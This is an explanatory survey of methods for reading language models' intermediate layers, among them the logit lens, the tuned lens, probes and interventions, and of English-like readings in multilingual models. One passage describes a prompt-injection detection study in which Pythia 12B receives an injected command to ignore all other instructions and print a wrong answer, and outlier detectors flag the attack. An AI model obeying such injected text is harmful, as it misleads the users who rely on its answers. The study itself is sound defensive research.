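# Reading the intermediate layers of language models: methods and their reliability

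## What a layer contains and what it means to read it

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers and turn only the last layer's output into a word. The earlier layers produce long lists of numbers that a person can't understand by looking at them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have devised many ways of turning these lists into something legible, such as a few words, a label, a number or a sentence. Any such procedure is a readout. Part of the interest in readouts comes from AI safety, since a model may compute something that never appears in its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys readouts for use in AI safety.

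### From text to a next-token distribution

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has its own vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens, and its own way of splitting text. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a learned table. The vector's length, d, is the same at every layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is typical, with 32 layers and d = 4,096. Models usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

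The attention block, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, with larger weights where the vectors at the two positions match in a way the model has learned. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The vector at "it" should draw on information from "chicken", but if the sentence ended in "wide", it should draw on "road" instead. Because the last word comes after "it", the vector at "it" may contain some information from both nouns. Only the vector at the last position can draw on the whole text, which is why many readouts start there.

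The other part, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their results to the vector that came in, and do not replace it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the output of the attention block, and f_l is the output of the feed-forward block. (The formula omits the rescaling that each block first applies to its input.) The vector after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

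This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, so the vector at an intermediate layer may contain information that no later layer uses. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes, since rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 17th number in the vector therefore means nothing by itself, but a direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers, can carry meaning. Every readout method needs a way to choose its directions.

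### From a vector to token scores

After the last layer, L, the model brings the vector to a standard size, a step called the final normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; the simpler RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, only divides by their root mean square. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

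Next comes the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. (Some authors write it with one column per token; the arithmetic is the same.) The model multiplies the vector by each row, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, or logit. Finally the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

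p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

We can work through this by hand in a toy model with d = 3 and four tokens. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the final vector at the last position is h_L = (7, 1, −5). Its root mean square is √((49 + 1 + 25)/3) = 5, so with all learned factors equal to 1 the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2, −1.0). The logit of "Rome" is 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 + 0 × (−1.0) = 3.

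| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.66 |
| Paris | (1, 3, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| the | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| blue | (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | 0.01 |

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

A researcher can also apply the same W_U to a vector from an earlier layer. Suppose the vector a few layers earlier was h_l = (5, 5, −5). It normalises to (1, 1, −1), which gives logits of 3 for "Rome", 4 for "Paris" and 1 for each of the others. The probability of "Paris" at this layer is therefore 0.68, against 0.25 for "Rome". The remaining layers add (2, −4, 0) to the stream, which leaves the score of "Rome" unchanged and lowers that of "Paris" by 2. (The arithmetic is this simple because both vectors have the same root mean square; in general, normalisation shifts every score slightly.) This early reading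 is called the logit lens, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes its result as the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream.

### Four questions about a layer

Someone who claims to have read a layer may have answered any of four questions:

- Is the information decodable, so that a person with access to the vector alone could recover it?
- What would the model output if it stopped at this layer?
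- Do later layers use the information?
- Can the model report the information, that is, put it into words when a user asks?

Decodability asks the least of a model. A vector can contain the right answer while the model outputs the wrong one, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) has a small counterexample that makes this plain. With invented numbers it runs as follows. A model has to choose between answers A and B. Its score for A is always 5; its score for B is 1 when A is right and 4 when B is right. The model answers A every time, yet anyone who looks at the score for B can tell the right answer without fail. The general rule is an inequality,

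H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

in which H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the right answer Z once one has seen the final vector R, the candidate scores S or only the top-scoring answer Ẑ. Each step in the calculation can lose information and none can add any.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains the same gap in terms of directions. A choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between their rows in W_U. For "Rome" and "Paris" in the toy model, that difference is (1, −2, 0), so the third number in the vector doesn't affect which of the two scores higher. If the third number separated texts about Italy from texts about France, a classifier fitted to labelled texts would find that distinction, but the model's output could not reflect it unless a later layer moved it into the first two numbers.

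Everything in the vector derives from the text, so a sufficiently complex decoder may work out a property itself from the information there. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple decoders, and distinguish properties that the vector encodes from those that someone could merely compute from it.

What a model can report differs from what it outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, borrows the notion of reportability from research on human consciousness and counts information as reportable if its holder can put it into words on request. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic distinguishes what its model Claude is saying at the moment from what it could talk about if asked.

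The main families of methods line up with the questions roughly like this.

| Method | What the researcher does | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own final normalisation and W_U to an intermediate vector | What the model would output if it stopped there |
| Tuned lens | Puts a map, trained for each layer to match the final output, before the logit lens | What the model would output if it stopped there, allowing for a change of format between layers |
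| Jacobian lens | Multiplies the vector by its average effect on the final layer, then applies the normalisation and W_U | Which words the vector disposes the model to produce now or later, and so what it could report |
| Probe | Fits a small classifier or a direction to labelled examples | Whether a chosen property is decodable |
| Description by a language model | Inserts the vector into a language model, which answers in sentences | Whether information is decodable, without a fixed list of labels |
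| Intervention | Changes the vector and lets the remaining layers run | Whether later layers use the information |
| Self-report | Asks the model about its own state | Whether the model can report the information |

Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses* that a probe needs labels chosen in advance and separate training for every layer, whereas the logit lens reuses a part the model already has. Language models can also describe vectors, and those trained to answer questions about another model's vectors are called activation oracles. Models that describe vectors don't need the labels, but their answers are uncertain because, as Barez and colleagues warn, such a model may reconstruct the original text from the vector and then infer a plausible answer from that text.

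### Decodable, used, reportable

The differences are easy to follow in a model trained only on balanced brackets. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, use such strings because every relevant quantity has an exact value at every position. In `([{}])`, each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. After the first three symbols, the nesting depth is 3 and the most recent open bracket is a curly one. The model needs the bracket's type to close it correctly, and the depth doesn't help. A probe might still recover the depth from the vector, perhaps because depth correlates with something the model does need. Depth would then be decodable but unused in choosing the closing bracket.

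The type of the open bracket is the reverse case. The model must use it to get the next symbol right but cannot report it, because its vocabulary contains brackets and no words. A full language model has the words, but it may still fail to report information it uses. *Verbalizable Representations* mentions the length of a line in characters as one kind of low-level bookkeeping that models represent. A model could use such a count to break every line at the right width and still give a wrong number when a user asks how long the line is.

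### Interventions

To find out whether later layers use information in an intermediate vector, a researcher has to intervene. This means altering the vector during a run, letting the remaining layers continue from the altered vector, and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run.

Ablation takes something away. To remove a direction w from a vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

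h′ = h − ((h · w)/(w · w)) w

Removing the direction w = (0, 1, 0) from the toy vector (5, 5, −5) leaves (5, 0, −5). If the model then loses an ability, the direction was necessary for it, provided that the removal did no other damage. Removing a random direction for comparison gives some idea of how much damage any removal would do. An unchanged output is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another path.

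Activation patching transplants a vector from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the vector at one layer and position, then runs the second twice, first unchanged and then with the saved vector in place of its own. If the answer shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the transplanted vector was enough to produce the difference in that context. A narrower version swaps only the part of the vector along a probe's direction.

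Researchers can also add a direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. In concept injection, they add the direction for some concept and then ask the model whether it notices anything. In all these cases, "used" means used for the behaviour the researcher measured. A direction that has no effect on answers about capitals may matter a good deal for another behaviour.

### Measures

Comparing readings across layers takes numbers, and four of them are common in this field.

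A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary when sorted by score, with 1 for the highest score. In the toy model, "Rome" has rank 2 at the intermediate layer and rank 1 at the end. Rank doesn't measure the distances between scores, so a token ranked 50th in a vocabulary of 100,000 can still have a negligible probability.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions P and Q:

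D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x. The result is zero when the distributions agree exactly and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. With the toy model's final output as P and the intermediate reading as Q, it is 0.46 using natural logarithms. The order matters, though only slightly here, since exchanging P and Q gives 0.47.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For (5, 5, −5) and (7, 1, −5), it is 65/75, or 0.87. These two vectors point in similar directions, but the top word is "Paris" for one and "Rome" for the other.

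AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the performance of a detector, such as a probe that scores texts for some property. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the detector ranks cases the wrong way round. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can reach 1.0 and still raise false alarms if its user sets the threshold too low.

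## Projecting layers onto the vocabulary in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

The cheapest way to read an intermediate layer is to treat it as the last one. The logit lens does this by putting the vector h_l through the model's own final normalisation, unembedding and softmax:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Repeating this calculation at every layer and position produces a grid of words, with text positions along one axis and layers along the other. The method needs no training, so anyone with a model's weights can try it. It produced sensible words for GPT-2 but mostly nonsense for GPT-Neo, a similar family of models.

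### GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist named the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The post deals mainly with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A commenter pointed to a paper on another language model, BERT, that had described essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

One test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. Later layers gave better guesses, which the last layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the reading changed from "million" to a comma. The correct word was "billion", but GPT-2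 actually predicted the comma, and the logit lens follows the model's output whether or not it is right.

GPT-2 uses one matrix both to look up token vectors at the start and to score tokens at the end, so projecting a starting vector returns the input token. After the first layer, however, the projection already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected early layers to resemble the input and later ones to change gradually toward the output. GPT-2 seemed to turn its input into a prediction almost at once, without keeping a copy of the input.

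Two commenters pointed out that the evidence for this was one-sided. The plots showed the KL divergence of each layer from the final output, and because KL divergence is not a distance, they suggested measuring from the input as well. On that measure the jump was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, which is too low to notice in a list of top tokens but well above chance. In one test sentence, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", although the word ranks first only in the last few layers. But at the position of the first "plasma", the token kept a strikingly high rank in every layer. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them.

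Ranks can also make the early layers seem closer to the final prediction than they are. A 2026 forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that in the smallest GPT-2, the median rank of the model's eventual top token over 60 prompts stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer. But the last step of the calculation adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the vector contains, and this amount correlates with the logarithm of the token's frequency (r = 0.656). Removing it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of that layer's apparent accuracy came from a constant boost to common words.

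A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, but the logit lens would then return meaningless results. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest thing to learn. Second, training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Both reasons apply to most transformers, so we would expect the logit lens to work on nearly all of them.

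### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the method on GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI, and extracted little of use. Running a layer's vector through the model's last layer before projecting it onto the vocabulary helped somewhat. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that even this variant gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

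They found a different failure in BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model, and in the smallest of Meta's OPT models, where the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. GPT-2 alone would suggest that transformers discard their input immediately, and BLOOM alone that they keep it through most of their layers.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the problem to two faults. One is that the logit lens assumes the remaining layers add nothing. If their additions have a non-zero average, every reading is off by the same amount. In the toy model with "Rome" and "Paris", the remaining layers added (2, −4, 0). If they did so for every text, the lens would always overrate "Paris", and adding the constant (2, −4, 0) before projecting would correct the error completely.

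To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the readings at each layer over a large body of text and compared them with the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits, even with the last layer included in the lens. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens typically gives the model's likely tokens a sixteenth of the probability that the model gives them. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by 0.0068 bits.

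A bias this large also undermines the natural description of the readings as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in. The direction of a rational forecaster's next revision can't be predicted, since anyone who knew the pattern could bet against the forecasts and win. But if the lens at layer 10 always gives "the" too low a probability, one can predict the direction of the next revision without looking at the text.

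The other fault is coordinate drift, where layers may store the same information along different directions. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the vector vary together. The matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and the final layer's often differed sharply from those just before it. A few entries with enormous variance add to the problem. Two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison unless they are removed.

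An example with two dimensions and two words shows what drift does. Let the unembedding have the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". A middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 3) and "dog" as (3, 0), and later layers swap the two axes. On a text about a cat, the normalised middle vector is (0, 1.41). The logits are 0 for "cat" and 1.41 for "dog", so the lens reads "dog" with a probability of 0.80. Now multiply the vector first by the matrix that swaps the axes:

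A = [0 1; 1 0], A · (0, 3) = (3, 0)

The lens then predicts "cat", again with a probability of 0.80. Adding a constant could not have achieved this. The later layers make the swap by adding (3, −3) on cat texts and (−3, 3) on dog texts, and these additions average to zero if both kinds are equally common. Without the swap, the lens would predict "cat" and "dog" equally often, so its measured bias would also be zero. It would still be wrong every time, even though the middle layer already separated the two cases perfectly.

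### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct both faults at once. Their tuned lens applies a learned matrix A_l and a learned constant b_l before the usual projection:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

A map of this form, a matrix plus a constant, is called affine. Each layer has its own map, while the language model, including W_U, stays fixed. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, A_l has about 17 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a new unembedding for each layer would need over 200 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this alternative took longer to train and often performed worse.

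The training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence D(p_L ‖ p_l) between the model's final distribution and the reading. Because the target is the model's own output, the map should predict the model's mistakes too, and the training does not reward it for extracting facts that the model itself fails to extract. The training also makes every layer's reading more like the final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that the tuned lens may therefore skip intermediate steps. Training starts from the identity map, which is the plain logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

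Belrose and colleagues judged the readings mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing uniformly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across these families, and at every depth in Pythia and GPT-NeoX. It also removed most of the bias in GPT-Neo. In BLOOM, the tuned lens did better whether or not they retained the model's last layer, so retaining that layer did not account for the gain.

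Two further results fit the idea that the maps undo drift. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, and the loss grows as the layers' covariance matrices become less alike (the correlation between loss and similarity is −0.78). Maps also keep working after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues applied maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Compared with maps trained on Vicuna itself, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text, and they found no significant difference on conversations.

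How well a trained map performs also indicates how much a layer's coordinates differ from those of the output. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, used this measure to study models that share one matrix between input and output, as GPT-2 does. They compared two versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After tuned-lens training, the reading at the input was still about 9.2 bits from the final output in the shared version, compared with 7.0 in the other. They suggest that the output end sends much stronger training signals early in training, which fits the shared matrix to the output and leaves the first layers with poor starting vectors. The two versions also differed in their training data, so sharing may not account for the whole gap. The effect can't explain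 the contrast between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, because GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-Neo models all share the matrix.

### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

A map with millions of entries could pick up patterns that the model itself doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues tested it by intervention. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the tuned-lens reading most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the vector's component along it to its average value, because setting it to zero can push a model into states that never occur naturally. They then removed each direction from the vector inside the model, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the output.

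At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. But even the directions with the least influence on the lens had some effect on the model's output, so later layers use parts of the vector that the lens does not.

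They also tested whether a lens's reading and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer, replaced the vector's components along them with those from another text, and compared the resulting shifts in the reading and the output. The shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

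A more practical experiment concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model processes. Pythia 12B answered questions from nine tasks, with or without an added command to ignore all other instructions and print a given wrong answer. Belrose and colleagues recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at each layer and passed these numbers to a standard outlier detector that had seen only normal prompts. For comparison, another detector measured how unusual the whole vector at the middle layer was. Five of the nine tasks show the range of results, in AUC:

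| Task | Tuned-lens readings | Logit-lens readings | Whole middle-layer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO (timing of events) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens clearly improves on the logit lens in the first two rows. In the last row, the middle layer contains an unmistakable sign of the attack, but most of it is missing from the scores of the possible answers.

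When the examples in a prompt have wrong labels, a model tends to imitate them, but earlier work had found that readings from its early layers can be more accurate than its final answer. The tuned lens also extended this finding to BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens had been useless. In these models, the accuracy of the readings under such prompts peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

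### Common words in the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and sorted the top readings by how common the tokens are in English Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of that text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the top readings, but only 33% of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early readings changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". When little context is available, a common word is the best guess, and later layers replace it as more information arrives.

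At the same early layers, the logit lens mostly returns rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. Tens of thousands of vocabulary items are rare, so a meaningless reading will usually be one of them.

But the tuned lens itself might produce the common words. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so training could have made the maps accurate mainly for frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues checked this in two ways on Pythia-6.9B. First, they compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average at the output. The tuned lens matched the output closely, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. Second, they trained new maps after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, which made it similar to that of much rarer words. "The" was still the second most frequent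 top reading in the early layers.

I would not put much weight on the first check, because a lens that ignored the vector and always returned the model's average output would pass it perfectly.

 

The second check is more informative, though it lowered the weight of only one word. A map that had learned to favour frequent tokens as a group could still favour "the". The early readings show that the best forecast an affine map can make from these layers is usually a common word, but not that the layers themselves contain a guess.

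The paper finds that when the model's next word is a determiner such as "the", that word first ranks first in the tuned-lens reading around layer 5, on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. Part of this gap is automatic, because a reading that starts out as a common word will match the model's final prediction early whenever that prediction is a common word.

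It is harder to find another explanation for the results on facts. For correct answers of three tokens, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In "New York City", for example, "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

Gupta and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on any lens. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows that the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) rank at the top by the middle layers, and that the model chooses among them later. To test this, they took a vector from a run in which the model was labelling a text as positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it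 was at a late one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B it didn't, apparently because near misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter were among the top tokens.

### Layers that stay unreadable

Decoding can be inaccurate even with a learned map. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters whose internal units are unusually easy to interpret. Each unit combines two values between 0 and 1 into "A and B" or "A and not B". In the model's middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned map.

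Oskin illustrates the difference with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which the model has to continue with "worst". The logit lens shows relevant words only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" appears at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. However, the comparison is biased towards the tuned lens, because Oskin read the logit lens only at the final position and the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant words.

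In the feed-forward blocks, 78% of the values that units combine are decisive detectors, meaning they are close to 0 or 1 and depend on the text. The logit lens could name what 38.7% of the units write into the stream. Allowing a learned map as well raised this to 65.3%, so drift explains much of the shortfall, but about 35% of the units still had no name. In the last layer, only about 10% had one. Drift can't explain this, because the learned map there is close to the identity. Units in that layer make fine adjustments to many tokens at once. Elsewhere, Oskin found a detector for clause and sentence boundaries, spread over 21 units, that corresponds to no token but still has a small effect on the model's predictions. These percentages come from one training run of an unusual architecture and may not hold for ordinary models.

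Ordinary models contain vectors that affect behaviour without projecting onto relevant words. Researchers extract what they call a function vector from runs in which a model performs some task, such as giving antonyms. Adding the vector to another run makes the model perform the task there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measures, across several models and tasks, how often such vectors steer the model while the logit lens fails to decode them. Later layers can use an antonym vector to produce an antonym once they have an input word, but the vector itself need not resemble any word.

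The unembedding can fail to express information even at the last layer, where drift between layers cannot be the cause. *Learning to Read Out* demonstrates this with partly trained models. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps ranks "is" above "are", but decoding the same final vector with the unembedding from the end of training reverses the order. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear probe distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's verb predictions were at chance. Even the best of the unembeddings from the other intermediate checkpoints did no better than chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers also stayed near chance, so the information was not available from the surface of the text.

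The same study shows that the length of this gap depends on how fast the unembedding learns. It compared small models of 31 million parameters, trained with different learning rates for that matrix. The slower the matrix learned, the larger the early gap between what a probe could decode and what the model could express. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. All the models ended with nearly the same loss.

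A nonsensical projection is therefore evidence that the vector as it stands would not yield a sensible next token, but only weak evidence that the layer lacks the answer. If a tuned lens recovers the word, the projection failed because the layer uses different coordinates from the final layer. If the tuned lens fails but a probe succeeds, the layer contains the information in a form that the unembedding can't express, and only an intervention can show whether later layers use it. If a linear probe also fails, the information is more likely to be absent, though the layer might still hold it in a form that no single direction captures.

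## English words in the middle layers of multilingual models

The logit lens sometimes returns a sensible word in the wrong language. When Meta's Llama-2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its last layer gives the correct 花, but several layers earlier the top token is the English "flower". In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the popular explanation that the model thinks in English and translates only at the end, and they reached a more cautious conclusion.

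### From French to Chinese by way of English

Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, which in a corpus of two trillion tokens is still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. Wendler and colleagues gave three tasks to the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the translation task, the prompt listed four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one. In the repetition task, the model had to copy a word. In the cloze task, it had to fill in the missing word in a short description, such as "ball" in a sentence about soccer and basketball.

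In the Chinese tests, Wendler and colleagues used 139 words that, like their English translations, are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. This let them compare the probabilities of pairs such as 花 and "flower" directly at every layer. Many German, French and Russian words take several tokens, so for those languages they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. They avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to match the final Chinese output would remove any English from its readings of the intermediate layers.

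In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Language with the higher probability | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits (a uniform guess would give 15) | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

English also came first in the smaller models, in the other languages and in Mistral-7B, which is from another company. The exception was repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own whole-word tokens. Estonian doesn't fit this well, since it overtook English in the middle layers when the 7-billion-parameter model copied Estonian words, even though only one of their 99 Estonian words is a single token.

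Token energy measures how closely a vector lines up with the rows of the unembedding W_U, compared with how closely those rows line up with one another. A token energy of 20% means that most of the vector points in directions that hardly affect any token's score. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and that the last layers turn the concept into a word of the target language. On this view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". The low token energy shows that the logit lens misses most of the vector, but it does not show that the missing part consists of concepts.

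### The nearest token

A vocabulary readout can only produce tokens. If a layer represents the idea of a flower independently of any language, the lens will still return whichever word scores highest. Northeastern's *Week 1* course notes suggest, as a similar alternative to the English-pivot explanation, that an unembedding trained mostly on English may project almost any vector more readily onto English tokens.

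A token's score is the product of the state's length, the length of the token's row in W_U, and the cosine of the angle between them. An English word can therefore score highest because its row is closer in direction to the state or because its row is longer. Common tokens may also get a constant boost, as in GPT-2. In a made-up example with three vectors, the first number in each vector stands for language, positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the second stands for the concept "flower". The state is (0, 1), so it contains the concept but nothing about language. The example omits normalisation because it would multiply both scores by the same factor.

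| Token | Row of W_U | Length | Cosine with the state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 花 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.80 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

The state points closer to 花, but the lens returns "flower". If the English row had the same length as the Chinese one, its score would fall to 1.27 and 花 would score higher. The rows of Llama-2-70B have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a gap this wide should be unusual. But when the state is almost equally close to both directions, a small difference in length is enough to change which word the lens returns.

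A general bias towards English can't explain why the lens finds "flower" rather than "house". The middle layers must hold something about flowers, and the dispute is only over whether it is in English. Examples from outside language make the nearest-token explanation more plausible. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the vision-language model LLaVA on images of a single colour. In some middle layers, the nearest token to an image patch was the English name of its colour more than 20% of the time. "Red" is the token closest to whatever the model uses to represent the colour, and it would be odd to conclude that the model had translated a red square into English.

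### Models trained mainly on other languages

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared how three 13-billion-parameter models process Japanese. The middle layers of Llama-2, which had 0.1% Japanese in its training text, favoured English. Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, showed both languages in its middle layers. LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones. When LLM-jp produced Chinese, its middle layers favoured Japanese, and when it produced French, they favoured English.

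Wu and colleagues found the reverse of Llama's behaviour in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. Its middle layers read as Chinese even when the text was English. These results show that the readings follow the training data, but they don't show whether a model uses its main language internally. The same readings would be expected from a model with language-neutral concepts whose nearest tokens come from its main language.

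BLOOM is more informative because no language dominates its training text. Wu and colleagues found no clear language in its middle layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning, but an English sentence and its Chinese translation still had more similar vectors there than two unrelated sentences did. BLOOM seems to share some representation of meaning across languages without using a language that the lens can decode.

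Model size may also affect which language the middle layers favour. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that the middle layers of larger models tend to favour answers in the language of the question over their English equivalents.

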